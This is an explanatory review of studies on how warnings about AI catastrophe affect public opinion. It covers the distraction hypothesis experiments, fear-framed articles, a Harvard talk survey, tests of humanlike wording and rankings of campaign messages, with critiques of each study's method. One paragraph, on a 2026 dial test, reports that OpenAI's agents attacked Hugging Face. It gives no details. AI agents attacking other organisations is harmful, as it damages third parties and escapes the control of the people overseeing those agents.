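According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, a claim close to the charge that extinction talk is marketing.

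Swoboda and colleagues reason that talk of existential risk would distract from current harms only if it made politicians focus on the future and that focus took away from work on current harms. They find little support for this, partly because attention to current harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction, though it might have grown faster without such talk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite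 real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines shown to each group would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
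|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual significance threshold, about three would appear true by chance even if all were false, so they corrected for the number of tests. Three effects in the table remain significant after the correction: both effects from the first experiment, and the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm in the third.

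The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, but it just missed the corrected threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, and its result is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Still, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second experiment's participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference from the third experiment might explain the gap.

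The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias and jobs. Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted this result in order to defend people who fear extinction, since she referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post that quotes her announcement, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

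In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. A participant can rate every danger a nine, but a front page, a research budget or a legislative session has limited room. An editor might drop a story about biased hiring software to make space for one about extinction, even if readers care about both. The survey questions also named the present harms, which would remind anyone who had briefly forgotten them. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on newsrooms, funders or legislators, and warnings of catastrophe may still distract them from present harms.

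### How far one article moves opinion

Several smaller studies measured how much a warning raises people's sense of danger. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One article focused on the risks, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

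The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". Readers found this article less credible than the others, which might have reduced its effect.

Opinions on policy followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in development the most. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so something other than tone could explain the differences.

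The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, tested the effect of real news items. In December 2022, 500 American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video, and their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent (Georgiadis, in *Paper Summary*). The group's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a second round in April 2023 with 350 Americans. The largest rise, 11 percentage points, followed an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Items from Fox News, which participants trusted less, tended to have less effect, but only 50 people saw each item, and the items differed in many ways besides their publisher.

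Neither round had a control group. In the first round, 40 per cent of participants reportedly became more aware of the risk. Participants listed likely causes of extinction before and after watching a video about AI and extinction, and they counted as more aware if AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. Someone who has just watched such a video will probably list AI whether or not the video was convincing, so measured awareness could hardly have gone down.

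### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

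Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to midpoints, and moving up one range took the median from 50 to 70. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times.

| Familiarity with the subject before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
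|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups had all started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts benefited more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may be easier to align with human values. But only two experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The other eight may already have heard the arguments.

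The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent when asked a similar question about probability that did not assume unimpeded companies. The talk might have little effect on people who would not have chosen to attend. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high.

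The survey also had no control group. People might raise their estimates after thinking about a danger for an hour, whatever the speaker said, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that these people had really changed their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker with a weak argument could also raise both estimates and confidence. Randomly assigning half of the audience to hear a sceptic instead could have shown whether newcomers respond to this particular argument or move towards the view of whichever speaker they hear.

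### Humanlike wording

Warnings about AI often describe it as something that thinks, wants and decides. Freire and colleagues argue that such language may lead people to blame the system instead of the people behind it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes readers' opinions.

Between January and May 2026, participants in the United States each read one of five packets, seven or eight pages long. Two were about large language models and two were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy on Amazon or watch on Netflix. For each kind of system, one packet used humanlike language and the other avoided it. For example, one passage about how nobody fully understands language models used the words "think and make the decisions they do" in the humanlike version and "the mechanisms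 behind them" in the plainer one. The fifth packet, which the team labelled "Doomsday", contained articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. After the team excluded people who had failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, including 97 who had read the Doomsday packet.

Participants answered questions before and after reading about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing is effective and whether AI is good for society. The team weighed the results with Bayes factors:

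Bayes factor = P(these results | reading has an effect) / P(these results | reading has no effect).

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the results are five times as probable if there is an effect as they are if there is none. A factor of one fifth means they are five times as probable if there is no effect, and a value near 1 is little evidence either way. Bayes factors are useful here because an ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect but can't provide evidence that there is none.

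When both kinds of system were analysed together, the evidence favoured humanlike wording having no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three measures of blame. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, participants' views on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker and favoured no effect on seven outcomes. The team found no evidence that the wording mattered more for either kind of system.

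Readers of the Doomsday packet took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). Their expectations about jobs did not change, nor did how much they blamed users and developers. The result was inconclusive on whether they thought humans could lose control of AI, the outcome closest to the packet's subject.

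The change in opinion about AI's effect on society is the most reliable of these results because participants answered the same question twice. The questions about safety testing and loss of control differed between the two surveys, so a change in answers could come from the change in questions. Comparisons between wordings don't have this problem because every group got the same two sets of questions. Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms in a short writing task afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7 and elsewhere call a factor of 2.9 weak.

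The articles' content therefore mattered more than whether they made AI sound human, at least within one sitting. Hearing for years that chatbots "think" could still have an effect that reading one packet of articles doesn't.

### Which message people say would make them act

Campaigners need more than a change of opinion, because few people name AI as a leading issue. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

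(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

"Best" here means that people preferred a message to the others on the list. These scores balance out to zero, so some theme must score below the others even if every message works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10. If everyone judged this correctly, extinction would lose every comparison between the two, though it is nearly as effective. The survey had no control group that saw no message, and nobody in it signed anything.

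The paper's summary also overstates the result. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. The mental health theme scored poorly because of one line about an AI therapist.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, but acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. Their results fit the idea poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death and did better. They also suggest that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which fits the success of messages about jobs and children.

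They wanted to find messages that mobilise people. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which has looked for groups that are receptive to warnings about AI and inclined to take civic action. They believe that the risk of extinction is real, and hope that laws passed out of concern for jobs or children will also make catastrophe less likely. So they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to rank last, but their aim shaped what they measured. A ranking helps a campaigner choose one slogan, but finding out whether warnings of extinction work at all requires a comparison with saying nothing.

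In Johanna's experiment, people who read a frightening or a hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. The effects were small, but they suggest that even the lowest-ranked message can be better than no message.

There are also doubts about the winning theme, job loss. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Zhang told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given an imminent date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one (UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*).

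An account of a real incident may persuade people more than warnings do. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect" (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Most participants had not heard of the attack.

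This is suggestive, but the firm published no figures and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced a line about AI making people dumber and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies might not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely.

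### How long the effects last

These studies measured opinions soon after people had read or heard a warning. Hou and colleagues' participants took 38 minutes on average to finish the study, and at Harvard the two surveys were about an hour apart. None of the published results include a later survey of the same people. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but did not test whether these did. If half the effect of the 2022 news items persisted, the 6.8-point rise in the estimated chance of extinction would shrink to about 3.4 points.

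There is even less evidence on whether warnings change what people do. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a petition for responsible AI development and recorded whether they supported and signed it, but their article reports only the ratings. Johanna asked what people intended to do over six months but did not check whether they did it.

Researchers have followed only one outcome, attention, for years, and they surveyed different people each time. The Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who mentioned AI, robots or computers without prompting. The share rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in August 2026 (Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*).

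The latest figure, from 300 respondents, has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the rise since December is probably real among the paid volunteers who take such surveys. The group thinks faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents may have caused it. The series measures how readily people think of AI as a threat, not how worried they are, since a person who lists AI third, after nuclear war and a pandemic, may still think extinction very unlikely. The August survey came before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, so a repeat would show whether September's alarm brought AI to mind for even more people.
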